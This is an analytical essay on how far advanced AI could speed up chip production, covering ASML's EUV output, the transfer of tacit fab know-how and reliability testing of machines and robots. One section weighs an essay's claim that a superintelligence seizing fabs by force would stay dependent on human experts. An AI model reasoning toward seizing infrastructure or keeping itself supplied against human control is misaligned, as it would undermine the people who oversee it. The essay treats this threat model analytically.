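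The chip industry has used AI for decades, according to the analyst newsletter *AI in the Semiconductor Industry* (Hutcheson, 2025). Early uses included lithography, scheduling and predicting equipment failures. By the late 1980s, some fabs had software that made decisions and acted on them with little human involvement. So the 14% growth that Coleman starts from already includes the benefits of several generations of AI. This may be why people in the industry tend to expect gradual improvement from the next generation. But the software of the 1980s couldn't do an engineer's whole job, so its record is weak evidence about the effects of AI that can.

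Suppliers also describe AI mainly as a way to improve existing work. Nvidia reports that TSMC uses Nvidia technology to improve turnaround time, energy use, yield and productivity. Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs* covers a panel where people from Exyte and the builders Bechtel and Jacobs described how AI and digital twins could help design and build fabs. So some fab builders share Coleman's expectation that AI will help with this work. The article also mentions labor shortages as an obstacle, which suggests that robots able to do construction work would be worth more than Coleman estimates for robots inside fabs.

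The practitioner who sounds most like a takeoff modeler is Jim Shiely of Siemens EDA, which sells software for designing and manufacturing chips. In *Manufacturing Intelligence*, a September 2026 article, he describes the industry as starting to resemble a "self-reinforcing acceleration loop". He compares this to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's idea that technological progress feeds on itself and keeps speeding up.

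Shiely expects engineers to test and use new ideas faster because AI would choose promising changes, run the simulations and coordinate the software. Engineers would then be limited by deciding which results to trust rather than by running experiments. He doesn't claim that anyone will build fabs faster, and he gives no figure for how much faster learning cycles will become. His chart of AI progress covers software tasks, not work in a fab.

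Shiely also expects human engineers to remain responsible for judging results. He therefore assumes less capable AI than Coleman does, yet sounds much more optimistic. The two don't necessarily disagree, because faster learning can greatly improve yields and processes while the number of fabs grows at nearly the same rate as before. Shiely's company would profit if chipmakers shared his optimism, which makes his concession that no simulation can replace measurements on real wafers more credible.

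### AI as a customer

Others in the industry mostly discuss advanced AI as a reason to build more fabs, and rarely as something that could help build them. *The atomic path to artificial general intelligence*, by the chip equipment maker ASM, treats AGI as a long-term goal that will need more advanced chips and "more capable fabs". ASM has an interest in saying so, since it sells equipment those fabs would need.

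Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company alone could require TSMC to more than double its capacity in the next decade, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang urges TSMC to expand capacity amid AI chip crunch* (2026). Doubling in a decade takes growth of only about 7% a year, far slower than the modelers' doubling times imply, though Huang was describing the minimum that one customer might need and not forecasting growth for the whole industry. Huang has also said that the "engineering, the science and the artistry" of TSMC's work are extremely hard, as Wccftech reports. He was responding to Musk's plan for a fab, so he was talking about a newcomer trying to match TSMC, not about AI that might outperform TSMC's own engineers.

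Patel comes closest to connecting the two debates. In a March 2026 interview, he said, as Wei does, that a fab takes two to three years to build, and pointed out that Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months. He expects a shortage of cleanrooms to be the main limit on fabs in 2026 and 2027, and ASML to be the limit by 2028 or 2029. He thinks ASML will make only a little over 100 EUV machines a year by 2030, even if it expands aggressively.

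His estimates still amount to faster growth than Coleman's baseline. He thinks chipmakers have 250 to 300 EUV machines and will have about 700 by the end of the decade, which is growth of roughly 18–23% a year. That is at least as fast as Coleman's forecast with AGI, even though Patel doesn't count on AI to speed up production at ASML. Leading-edge capacity doesn't grow exactly in step with the number of EUV machines, because newer machines work faster and different chips need different amounts of EUV printing. But the comparison shows that ordinary uncertainty about the baseline is about as large as the effect Coleman expects from AGI.

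The supply of AI chips could grow faster still. Patel puts current AI data center capacity at 20–30 gigawatts and calculates that 700 EUV machines could support up to about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year in 2030. If the 20–30 gigawatts is also a year's worth of chips, as he seems to mean, the supply would double about every 15 to 18 months. He describes the 200 gigawatts as a ceiling, since it assumes nobody uses EUV machines for phones or laptops. He also thinks AI companies have already taken most of the capacity they can get from those products.

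Patel gave an interviewer two reasons why ASML doesn't double or triple its investment. Its supply chain is slow to expand because it depends on thousands of suppliers and a small number of specialists. ASML and its suppliers also haven't tried to expand as fast as they could. They have lived through booms and busts, and Patel says they aren't "AGI-pilled", meaning they don't believe AI will create anything like the demand AI companies expect. Each company in the chain therefore plans for somewhat less than its customers want, and in some cases half as much.

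Today's growth rates therefore partly reflect what the industry expects to sell, so they don't show how fast it could physically grow. Large enough prepaid orders would probably speed up growth even without better AI. Coleman's 14% baseline has the same problem, since companies only build the capacity they think they can fill. If demand for AI chips were enormous, as takeoff modelers usually assume, forecasts based on the industry's current plans would be too low. How much too low depends on how long suppliers need to expand, which is Patel's other reason.

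Patel has a financial interest in the subject. About 60% of his firm's business comes from industry clients, including AI companies and chipmakers, and the rest from hedge funds. Both groups pay for early warnings about shortages. But he publishes specific numbers that others can check, and he says nearly all his clients tell him his forecasts are too high.

Patel is much more cautious about the 2030s. He says that by 2035 "things are just so radically different" that it is hard to make an estimate. He gives a "very, very low probability" to a simple replacement for EUV that manufacturers could scale up easily. Such a replacement is one of the findings that would change Coleman's mind. When the interviewer pointed out that people had also thought rockets were too complicated before Musk built them, Patel conceded that "maybe it's possible".

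## Can the know-how of running a fab be recorded and copied?

When Huang speaks of the "artistry" of TSMC's work, he is describing tacit knowledge, the economists' and philosophers' term for know-how that people use but haven't written down, and may be unable to write down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell."

If most of a fab's know-how is tacit, an AI that had read every manual still couldn't run one, and every new fab would have to wait for experienced people. The length of the wait would depend on the kind of know-how. People call at least four different things tacit, and an AI could copy some of them much more easily than others.

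### Four kinds of unwritten know-how

Manual skill is the closest to Polanyi's idea. A technician replacing a part inside a vacuum chamber has to fit the seal so that it doesn't leak and avoid leaving particles behind, and learns this mostly by doing it. Software can't take over this skill without a robot that has good enough hands.

An experienced engineer may recognize the probable cause of a fault from the pattern of defects on a wafer, having seen similar patterns before. Companies can write down some of this knowledge. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) describes a chipmaker that gives each fab receiving a new process a large binder that includes a section on failure patterns.

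Fabs also have undocumented recipes and settings. The official recipe covers how to run a step but often omits what else the developers tried. Appleyard and colleagues found that the details of failed experiments often survive only in one engineer's lab book or memory. A team without that engineer can follow the recipe, but may repeat the failures when it has to change something. This is probably the easiest kind of know-how to record, because someone could have put it into words or numbers at the time.

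Finally, some knowledge is spread across suppliers and teams, so nobody has all of it. ASML sends a huge team to TSMC to install its EUV machines, even though TSMC's own technicians are very good, according to Chip Chatter's *My takes on Dwarkesh's chip questions*, a blog post by someone who interned at a fab. TSMC also runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but relies on the gas company Linde in Arizona. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that an outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. An AI that had learned everything TSMC's process engineers know might still not know how to prevent such a failure.

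### How much do chipmakers learn from each other?

In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), the economists Irwin and Klenow measured how much chipmakers learn from experience and how much of that learning spreads to rivals. They used quarterly shipments by 32 companies between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, a common type of memory chip. Most of the learning in this industry leads to higher yields. A company may have to throw away 90% of its output early in a chip's life and less than 10% later.

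The companies' costs were secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model, a company with a larger market share can charge a larger markup. If *p* is the market price, *s* the company's share and *η* the elasticity of demand, the company's marginal cost is *p*(1 + *s*/*η*). Marginal cost here means the cost of making one more chip, minus what the company will save later from the extra experience. They set *η* at −1.8, so a company with 20% of the market would have a marginal cost of about 89% of the price.

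Irwin and Klenow estimated that costs fall by an average of 20% each time a company's experience doubles. A chip made by another company added about 30% as much to a company's experience as one it made itself, whether or not the two companies were in the same country. They also found that experience with one generation of memory chips helped with the next in only two of seven cases, and only marginally.

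We can use these estimates to work out roughly how much sharing all know-how would lower costs. If a company has made *Q* chips of one generation and its rivals have together made *R*, its unit cost is proportional to (*Q* + 0.3*R*)^−0.32. If an AI gave the company full access to its rivals' experience, the 0.3 would become 1.

| Company's share of all past output | Cost reduction from full access to rivals' experience |
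|---|---|
| 0% (a newcomer) | 32% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 90% | 2% |

A newcomer would gain a lot from other companies' know-how, but TSMC, which makes over 90% of the most advanced chips, would gain almost nothing. So pooling know-how would mostly increase the number of companies able to run leading-edge fabs. The calculation extends results for old memory chips to a very different product and measures costs instead of time, so its exact percentages don't mean much.

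For TSMC, how well know-how moves between its own fabs matters more. Irwin and Klenow couldn't test this because they had no data on individual plants. They cite IBM engineers who said their plants in Germany and Vermont immediately shared any improvement in yield. They also cite a study of the Japanese industry whose author thought such learning was only partly transferable.

### What happens when a process moves to another fab?

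*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) provides better evidence on moves within a company, from cases where a company developed a process in one place and then started manufacturing with it. Some of what engineers learn during development applies only where they learned it, so the company loses that knowledge in the move. Companies did better if they had a dedicated development fab, put it near the production fab and used the same equipment in both.

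Appleyard and colleagues, including Hatch and Mowery, describe an earlier version of this analysis. It tracked defects per square centimeter of wafer, using data the University of California, Berkeley, had collected from fabs around the world. Fabs that started a new process with many defects found it very hard to catch up, especially if the process was close to the leading edge.

The analysis also supports the takeoff modelers on one point. Fabs learned faster when managers assigned more engineers to experiments and problem-solving, rather than learning automatically by making more chips. Hatch and Mowery add that a new process slows learning on a fab's existing processes because it draws engineers away from them. If engineers are the scarce resource, millions of AI engineers could help a great deal, at least until the fab runs short of tools and wafers for their experiments.

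Appleyard and colleagues simulated the cost of starting production with a poor yield for eight processes that made the same type of memory chip, assuming that every company paid $1,000 to process a wafer. A chip would cost about $15 if every chip on the wafer worked. One company that started early with a poor yield paid almost $14 more per chip than the company with the best yield, and some of the differences between companies lasted more than three years.

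Case studies of two chipmakers, under invented names, suggest why some transfers of a process to a new fab go better than others. Supreme Technologies developed a memory process in which about 90% of the steps were new, compared with a usual 50–55%. Eighteen months in, it replaced all but one member of the core team. Less than six months before the transfer, it switched to a different receiving fab, which used wafers of a different size. The project ran about a year late.

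Multiplex Electronics was much more careful. It brought production staff to the development site for six months to a year and assigned 20–30 people to each move. The old and new fabs each did part of the processing on more than 200 test wafers to check that their results matched. The company expected the new fab's yield to be within 1% of the original's. Introducing this system in full had taken about six years.

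Appleyard and colleagues conclude that the skills seem to belong to organizations and not only to individuals, so a company that hires a rival's best engineers may still be unable to reproduce its process. This is a problem for newcomers that recruit from established fabs, as Musk's Terafab does. It also means an AI couldn't learn everything by interviewing engineers one at a time. But an AI that worked with every team might understand better than any one team how their knowledge fits together.

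### Copying a fab without understanding it

In the 1980s, Intel's yields dropped whenever it moved a new process from development to production, then recovered. The company called the resulting curve the "Intel U", according to its technical journal (Intel, 1998). It responded with "Copy Exactly!", a method that tries to reproduce everything about the original fab instead of working out which parts matter.

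The method makes sense because so many things can go wrong. Suppose a new fab changes 50 settings to suit its own building and tools, and its yield falls. Any one of the changes, or several together, could be responsible, and each test takes weeks or months. If the new fab changes nothing, its engineers don't have to know which settings matter. McDonald, in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method*, explains that problems were simple to trace when few things varied between fabs, but that moving a process became more complicated with chips whose smallest features were about one micron. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, reviewed that generation at Intel and concluded that engineers' uncontrolled improvements could limit a new fab's output.

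In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a transcript published by a Stanford entrepreneurship program, Craig Barrett, a former head of Intel, says Intel's factories have the same equipment and recipe, and even the same paint, floor tiles and air conditioning. He admits this drives many of his engineers nuts, because they want to adjust things locally. China Daily (2006) reported that Intel also tried to match the color of workers' gloves and the type of fluorescent light.

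Copy Exactly is good evidence that a company can copy know-how without putting it into words, because nobody at Intel needed to know whether the gloves mattered. An AI could presumably apply the same method in much more detail by comparing thousands of measurements between two fabs every minute and pointing out each difference.

But besides copying objects and settings, Intel had employees from its other fabs spend more than a year at the development site in Oregon, each learning a small part of the new recipe, according to China Daily. The method also requires a working fab to copy and suppliers who can deliver the same tools again, so it helps much more with the tenth fab of a generation than with the first.

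Exact copying can also slow improvement. At Multiplex Electronics, which used a very similar method, a committee had to approve every change to a process before all the fabs adopted it, and requiring identical tools sometimes delayed the use of better ones. An AI might make these decisions in minutes if it already had the test results. Intel's claim that the "Intel U" has disappeared deserves some caution, since the company was describing its success in its own journal. Copying a process reliably also doesn't make it a good one. Patel and colleagues write that Intel later made disastrous decisions for more than a decade.

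### How did TSMC move its know-how to Arizona?

TSMC's first attempt to make chips in the US went badly. In 1996 it set up WaferTech, a fab in Washington state, with three of its customers. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, recalled "a series of ugly surprises". Patel and colleagues report that the fab needed four years to reach normal operation, and even then its profit margin on identical products was 20–25% lower than in Taiwan. Chang blamed problems with costs, people and culture, so the failure to transfer know-how was only part of the problem.

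The first Arizona fab did much better. In October 2024, the head of TSMC Arizona, Rick Cassidy, said its early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. At first sight, this suggests that a company can copy all of its know-how to another continent and even improve on it.

Patel and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the comparison. TSMC had already run the process in volume in Taiwan for more than two years, so its engineers had found good settings before they moved it. The Arizona fab also started mostly with small chips of around 100 square millimeters, while a fab in Taiwan was making Nvidia chips of almost 800. Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. If defects were scattered at random, averaging one per 10 square centimeters, about 90% of the small chips would have none, compared with 45% of the large ones. A four-point difference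 could easily come from the choice of products.

Moving the know-how took a lot of people and time. According to *The Silicon Leash*, a blog essay by dnhkng that cites press reports, more than 600 American employees trained in Taiwan for 12–18 months. TSMC also needed experienced engineers from Taiwan, though a reliable count of how many it sent is hard to find. Patel and colleagues think only a limited number of these engineers are available to start up foreign fabs, and that a fab in the United Arab Emirates might have taken some away from Arizona. TSMC also brought three of the five main construction companies from Taiwan.

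Staff can spend 12–18 months training while a fab is being built, so training doesn't necessarily delay its opening. In Arizona, TSMC had three years between breaking ground and the first engineering wafers, which left time for this. Training time would matter more if robots cut construction to a year. It would also matter more if a company wanted to open 20 fabs at once, since each would need experienced staff and there would be few fabs in which to train them.

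### Would an AI need human experts for 10–20 years?

In the same essay, dnhkng takes the objection furthest, claiming that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would depend on chip factories run by humans for at least 10–20 years. dnhkng argues that if it seized control by force, it would lose access to what experts know, because it could watch them work but couldn't see the reasoning behind a remark like "something feels wrong with this run".

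This is a serious problem for a hostile AI. It might capture a fab with all its tools, recipes and sensor data, but the engineers could leave, refuse to explain things or give wrong answers. The AI might not notice a wrong answer until it had ruined months of production, because leading-edge wafers take months to get through a fab. Suppliers could also stop sending spare parts and the teams that install and repair their machines. Even a brilliant AI would then have to rediscover a lot by trial and error.

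But dnhkng never calculates the 10–20 year figure. The essay lists 3–5 years to build a fab, 2–3 years to qualify a new supplier of chemicals, 7–10 years to build a rare earth processing plant and 17 years for ASML to develop EUV lithography. Building the rare earth plant before the fab would take 10–15 years, but they don't have to be built in that order. ASML spent those 17 years inventing a technology that now exists. An AI with working machines to study and take apart would have a much easier task, though possibly still a long one.

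The gap between TSMC's and Samsung's yields is probably the best evidence that outsiders can't easily work out what TSMC knows. Both companies buy the same machines from ASML, but dnhkng puts 2025 yields for the 3-nanometer generation at over 90% for TSMC and around 50% for Samsung, and says Samsung has been trying to catch up since 2018 or 2019.

The comparison has weaknesses, some of which appear in the essay's footnotes. The yields for the previous generation are analysts' estimates, because the companies keep the real figures secret. At 3 nanometers, Samsung also uses a newer transistor design than TSMC, so it was learning a different and probably harder process. And Samsung's engineers have had no access to TSMC's fabs, so their difficulties in learning from outside don't show what an AI could learn from inside.

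The essay also contradicts itself. As an example of know-how that is hard to extract, dnhkng describes a tool that runs slightly hot and a morning shift that knows how to compensate. Later, the essay explains the failure of Soviet central planning with a similar example, a factory manager who knew that one machine needed special calibration in cold weather. But there it says that modern machine learning can "automate tacit knowledge". If software can learn the Soviet machine's quirks, it can probably learn the hot tool's too. One could answer that the examples of successful software, from companies such as Amazon and Walmart, rely on data that their owners want to collect. In that case the difficulty is getting people to cooperate, and has little to do with whether anyone can put the knowledge into words.

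Most of the takeoff scenarios discussed so far assume that companies would be eager to use AI and don't involve a hostile takeover of TSMC, so the essay's argument has little bearing on how fast chip production would grow in them. It is more relevant to whether an AI that seized power could keep itself supplied with chips. Even then, the evidence suggests that the AI would remain dependent for some years, but isn't enough to estimate how many.

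### What if an AI learned from every engineer at once?

Takeoff modelers have a strong reply to the objection that much of this know-how is tacit, which is that know-how nobody has written down can still leave traces. An AI could record which charts an engineer looked at, what the engineer changed and whether the next wafers improved. It could ask engineers about each decision as they made it and keep the results of every failed experiment. If it followed 1,000 engineers for a month, it would see about 83 years of engineering work, more than anyone could see in a career.

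The larger advantage comes once an AI has been trained, because a company can copy it as often as it likes, whereas TSMC had to train each of its American employees for a year or more. If one copy found out why a tool in Taiwan was producing defects, the copies in Arizona could have the explanation within minutes. A new fab could open with the whole company's experience, and would lose none of it when people retired or joined a competitor. Companies already share improvements between plants, as IBM's engineers did in the 1980s, but AI would make this much faster.

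The reply seems right about undocumented settings and much of the judgment about faults. Chipmakers have already started to organize such knowledge. Jones writes in Soft Machines that TSMC keeps a formal record of its trade secrets and rewards the employees who develop them. Jones also expects companies to capture data from their machines and use it to train AI. But a new fab would still need people or robots with the manual skill to do the work, though an AI might teach technicians faster than today's courses do.

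An AI would first need access to the information, which can be hard to get in a fab. In SEMI's *Unlocking AI in Highly Demanding Chip Manufacturing Environments* (2023), the founder of a company that sells AI to manufacturers wrote that AI had largely failed to deliver on its promise in chipmaking. Many fabs weren't connected to the internet, and they often kept sensor data, quality tests and maintenance logs in separate databases. Money and better software could fix much of this, and fabs may have improved since 2023.

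Cooperation could be harder to get. TSMC would have to let an AI see its most valuable secrets, and ASML and other suppliers would have to share theirs. Each company might agree to train an AI for its own use but refuse to share what that AI learned with the others. Engineers might also withhold what they know if they expected the AI to replace them.

The fab's instruments would also have to record the right signals. If nobody measures the humidity near a tool, an AI can't learn from the data that it matters. Nor can an AI learn the effect of a measured variable that never changes. The SEMI article warns that a standard analysis can miss variables that are normally stable, even though a sudden change in one may disrupt the whole process. This is a problem for companies that combine AI with Copy Exactly, because the more closely their fabs match, the less an AI can learn by comparing them.

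Random variation also makes it harder to learn from experiments. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) used detailed yield data from five chip plants to simulate how often the same controlled experiment would give the wrong answer in each. In all but the best plants, yields varied so much for unrelated reasons that it would be hard to tell whether a change had helped. An AI could analyze the results better and combine data from many fabs, but for some questions it would still need to run more wafers.

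Current uses of AI in fabs don't yet test the modelers' reply. Coleman's work at Samsung and TSMC's use of Nvidia's technology show that chipmakers will give AI some access to their production data, but both mostly involve improving fabs that already run. A better test would be to open two copies of an existing fab, use an AI trained at the original in only one of them, and compare how quickly their yields rose and how many experienced people each needed.

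## How far do the supply and reliability of machines limit the pace?

An AI that knew everything TSMC knows would still need machines to make chips. Chip engineers object that ASML and the other toolmakers can't expand fast enough, and that a fab can't trust a new machine, or a robot that repairs one, until it has worked for a long time without failing. More money and labor would help a lot with supply, but they can't shorten some reliability tests.

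### How many EUV machines does ASML make?

ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to *Financial performance*, part of its annual report. Four were High-NA, a newer type that prints finer patterns, and the other 44 were low-NA, the type chipmakers use in volume production today. ASML will be able to ship about 65 low-NA machines in 2026, according to its *Transcript video Q2 2026* (2026), so Coleman's yearly figure is right for 2026.

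ASML plans to add 30% to this capacity for 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028 (ASML, *Press Release Financial Results Q2 2026*, 2026). That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Sterling and Vifflin's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (2026) reported that the plan might ease worries about a bottleneck slowing the AI boom. By October, ASML no longer expected the planned output to meet demand in either year and was looking for ways to add more in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

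Only seven months earlier, Patel had expected ASML to make a little over 100 machines a year by 2030, even if it expanded aggressively. ASML may now reach that rate two years sooner, which is a good reason not to treat industry forecasts as physical limits. But its plans are still far from what would change Coleman's mind: more than 200 machines a year within two years.

Patel estimates that chipmakers have 250 to 300 EUV machines. If ASML delivers 65 more in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, the total would roughly double in three years, to between 510 and 560. Few machines are likely to be retired in that time, since about 95% of the lithography systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. To double the total in one year, ASML would have to deliver 250 to 300 machines, which is 3.8 to 4.6 times the 65 assumed for 2026. To double it again the next year, ASML would have to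 deliver 500 to 600.

Newer machines also print faster. ASML's next low-NA model, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one. If all the machines ASML makes in 2028 were this model, they could print about 2.8 times as many wafers as the machines it sold in 2025. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs. According to Tom's Hardware, these can add capacity much sooner than new machines or fabs.

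### How many fabs can one year's output equip?

A 3-nanometer fab that starts 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month needs 80 to 100 lithography scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*. These include EUV machines and DUV machines, which use deep ultraviolet light to print the less demanding layers. The most advanced DUV machines, called immersion machines, keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025 and expects to ship about 130 in 2026. It has the same expansion plans for them as for low-NA EUV.

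| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Immersion machines | Fabs equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | 131 | 1.8–2.2 |
| 2026 | about 65 | about 130 | 2.0–2.4 |
| 2027 (planned) | about 85 | about 170 | 2.5–3.2 |
| 2028 (if ASML goes ahead) | about 110 | about 220 | 3.3–4.1 |

The last column is the total number of machines divided by 80 to 100. These figures could be too high because many of the machines go to other kinds of fabs. Memory makers alone accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

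It could also be too low. The 80 to 100 scanners probably include simpler DUV machines, and ASML sold almost 150 of those in 2025 that the table leaves out. If a fifth of a fab's scanners were EUV machines, which is only an assumption, 65 would be enough for three or four fabs. So a year of ASML's current output equips perhaps two to four leading-edge fabs, if memory makers don't take too many of the machines. (At the 2025 rate, supplying all the logic fabs that Terafab's stated goal implies would take 70 years, by Tom's Hardware's estimate.)

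Tools other than lithography machines could also be bottlenecks. The same fab needs hundreds of etching tools, hundreds of deposition tools and more than 100 tools for measurement and inspection. Other companies make most of these, and they would have to expand their own supply chains. A fab that has all its EUV machines but only half its etchers can't produce at full capacity.

### Which delays would money and labor remove?

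Coleman says an EUV machine takes 12 to 18 months to be delivered. Assembly takes only four or five of those months, so most of the wait is for parts or for a place in the queue. Assembly and setup in the fab together take seven to nine months, which he says fits his own experience.

The queue has since grown. At the end of 2025, ASML had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, equal to about 14 months of sales. By October 2026 it was taking orders for 2028, and some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030.

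A long assembly time doesn't by itself limit how many machines ASML can make. At 65 machines a year and about four and a half months each, ASML has around 24 machines in assembly at any time. To make 200 a year without assembling each one faster, it would need to work on 75 at once, which would take about three times the space, staff and parts.

The parts are harder to get. ASML says suppliers provide about 80% of its materials. Many EUV parts are so specialized that using a second supplier makes no economic sense. The German company Trumpf makes the lasers that drive the EUV light source, and Carl Zeiss SMT, also German, is the only supplier of the mirrors and other optics. According to the *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report, Zeiss's production capacity limits the number of lithography machines ASML can make.

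ASML gives several reasons why expansion is slow. Its suppliers have to be able and willing to invest, and they need time to put up and equip buildings. Governments have to issue permits. Engineers with the right skills are scarce, and ASML usually can't hire them from other industries, so it trains them itself. ASML also worries about ending up with more capacity than its customers want.

| Delay | Main cause | What more money and labor would do |
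|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a delivery slot | Order queue | Remove it, once output catches up with demand |
| Expanding ASML, Zeiss and other suppliers | Cautious investment, permits, construction | Prepaid orders remove the caution, but permits and buildings still take time |
| Finding staff | Few trained specialists | Shorten it as more people, or AI and robots, learn the work |
| Making the optics, then assembling and testing a machine | Physical processing | Allow more machines at once, but each takes almost as long |

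ASML's accounts suggest that caution about demand matters a lot. In 2025 it spent about €1.6 billion on property, plant and equipment, 24% less than the year before, and returned €8.5 billion to its shareholders. It could have afforded to invest several times as much. It has also been lending Zeiss money to expand, with about €1.9 billion outstanding at the end of 2025, so a shortage of cash is unlikely to be the main problem at Zeiss.

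The jump from 44 low-NA machines in 2025 to about 65 in 2026 probably came mostly from capacity that ASML and its suppliers already had or could quickly free up. ASML's outlook improved sharply only in the last months of 2025, which left too little time to build new factories. The jump is therefore weak evidence about how fast ASML and its suppliers could grow once they have used up their spare capacity.

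Ordinary office work causes some of the delay. ASML's engineers complained that slow processes kept them from engineering, and in January 2026 the company announced a reorganization that could cut a net 1,700 positions, mainly leadership roles. Coleman's AGI would presumably help with this kind of work, but it would help much less with polishing a mirror.

### How long does it take to prove that a machine is reliable?

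Availability is the share of time that a machine is able to work. It depends on how often the machine fails and how long repairs take. The mean time between failures, *M*, is the hours a group of machines has run divided by the number of failures. If repairs take *R* hours on average, and we ignore planned maintenance, availability is *M* / (*M* + *R*).

A machine's availability alone doesn't determine how much it will disrupt a fab. A machine that runs for 9 hours between failures and takes one hour to fix has an availability of 90%. So does a machine that runs for 900 hours and takes 100 hours to fix, but it stops for about four days at a time. If a fab has only a few machines of the second kind, wafers might pile up in front of them.

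ASML says its High-NA machines are approaching 90% availability. At 90%, a machine would be unavailable for about 36 days a year.

A fab can only find out how often a new type of machine fails by running it. Suppose failures happen at random, at a constant rate. Machines with a true mean of *M* hours between failures then have a chance of e^(−*T*/*M*) of running for a total of *T* hours without any. If the testers want confidence *C* that the mean is at least *M*, this chance must be no higher than 1 − *C*. They therefore need

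*T* = −ln(1 − *C*) × *M*

hours of running without a failure. To show a mean of 1,000 hours with 90% confidence, they need about 2,303 tool-hours, or ten days on ten tools. If one tool fails during the test, the requirement rises to about 3,890 tool-hours, or 16 days.

| Mean time between failures to show | Tool-hours without a failure, at 90% confidence | Time on 10 tools | Time on 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
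| 1,000 hours | 2,303 | 10 days | 1 day |
| 10,000 hours | 23,026 | 96 days | 10 days |
| 100,000 hours | 230,259 | 2.6 years | 96 days |

Running more tools at once shortens this kind of test, so a company with enough money can finish it quickly. That's harder with EUV machines, since ten of them are almost two months of ASML's 2026 output. But a chipmaker doesn't have to keep them out of production for testing, because hours spent making chips count too.

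This calculation doesn't work for wear. A bearing that wears out after 5,000 hours will pass a ten-day test, whether the test uses ten tools or a thousand. To see the failure, someone has to run at least one tool for 5,000 hours, which takes almost seven months.

Testers can sometimes speed up wear by running a part hotter or faster. If that wore out the bearing five times as quickly, they could finish in about six weeks. But they first need to know that the harsher conditions cause the same kind of wear as normal use. Chipmakers have the same problem when they test how long finished chips will last. An AI could probably design better tests, and it could learn from the wear on thousands of older machines, but a new material or mechanism might still fail in a way that no older machine has.

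This objection is much stronger for new designs than for copies of existing ones. Chipmakers have run thousands of ASML's older machines for years, so they already know what tends to break and when. If robots built 20 copies of an existing fab with the same models of tools, the fabs would have to qualify each tool, but they wouldn't have to prove again that the designs are reliable. An AI that invented a much better etcher would have to wait for reliability results on the new design.

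High-NA is a recent example of how long a new design can take to reach volume production. ASML shipped the first model meant for that purpose in April 2025. By the end of that year, its customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines, and by October 2026 Intel alone had run over a million. Even so, ASML doesn't expect the machines to start supporting volume production until 2027. Intel and Samsung plan to use them this way in 2028, and TSMC expects to wait until 2030 or 2031.

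Reliability explains only part of this. Chipmakers usually introduce a new kind of machine together with a new manufacturing process, and TSMC can wait because its current machines are still good enough.

### How much could AI maintenance add?

Fabs and toolmakers already use AI to predict when a machine will fail, so technicians can replace a part before it breaks. ASML's finance chief says the company's service engineers use AI diagnostics to make preventive maintenance more efficient, but he gives no figures.

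Porsche Consulting's *From Hype to Impact*, a white paper written with members of the industry association SEMI, gives some figures. It cites a claim by Applied Materials that fabs using AI for maintenance have cut unplanned downtime by up to 40%, which means the typical fab gained less. It also cites a 2024 industry report, which Porsche Consulting helped produce, for a 9% increase in throughput at plants that use AI to schedule their work. Applied Materials sells to fabs and Porsche Consulting sells advice to manufacturers, so a fab's own maintenance records would be better evidence than either figure.

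Suppose the 40% cut in unplanned downtime is right and applies to EUV machines with 90% availability. If all their downtime is unplanned, availability rises to 94% and output rises by 4.4%. If half the downtime is planned, output rises by only 2.2%. Across the 250 to 300 EUV machines in use, that would be like adding 6 to 13 machines. ASML makes 65 a year, so this is a useful gain, but it happens only once. Low-NA machines have been in volume production for years and may already have more than 90% availability, in which case they have less to gain.

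Porsche Consulting also predicts that AI will raise measures such as yield and tool uptime by up to 20%. A machine that is already available 90% of the time can raise its uptime by at most 11%, to 100%. The prediction could still be right for older or badly run tools. Fewer surprise breakdowns would also shorten the queues between process steps, so wafers might get through the fab sooner even if total output hardly changed.

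### Would maintenance robots need months of testing?

Coleman expects months of testing because one wrong seal could be so costly. He thinks robots would have to prove much more reliable than people, and that reliability is a particular weakness of the type of AI they would use today.

He's right that a bad repair can be expensive. Semiconductor Engineering's *Lessons From 30 Years In The Trenches* warns that a fab may not notice an early mistake until the end of production, which could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. The author's company sells software for catching such mistakes, which gives him a reason to stress the danger. Fabs also check a tool after a repair and run test wafers through it. These checks should catch most wrong seals before they do much damage, but a mistake that passes them can be expensive.

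The formula for machine failures can roughly estimate how long the testing would take if we count repairs instead of hours. To show with 90% confidence that a robot makes fewer than one serious mistake in 10,000 repairs, a fab would need its robots to complete about 23,000 repairs without one. If each robot does five repairs a day, ten robots would need about 15 months, and 100 robots about six and a half weeks. So Coleman's estimate of months is reasonable for a trial in one fab, but a large enough trial could be faster.

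Robots running the same software don't make mistakes independently. If the software confuses two types of seal, every robot will confuse them, and thousands of correct repairs on other parts won't reveal the problem. The trial would therefore have to cover every kind of repair, including rare ones. A fab could also reduce the risk more simply, for example by printing a code on each seal for the robot to scan.

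Identical software also has an advantage that Coleman doesn't consider, because a successful trial counts for every copy. The months of testing would therefore delay the first fab that uses robots, but probably not the next 50 if they have the same tools. If one robot made a mistake, its maker could correct all of them.

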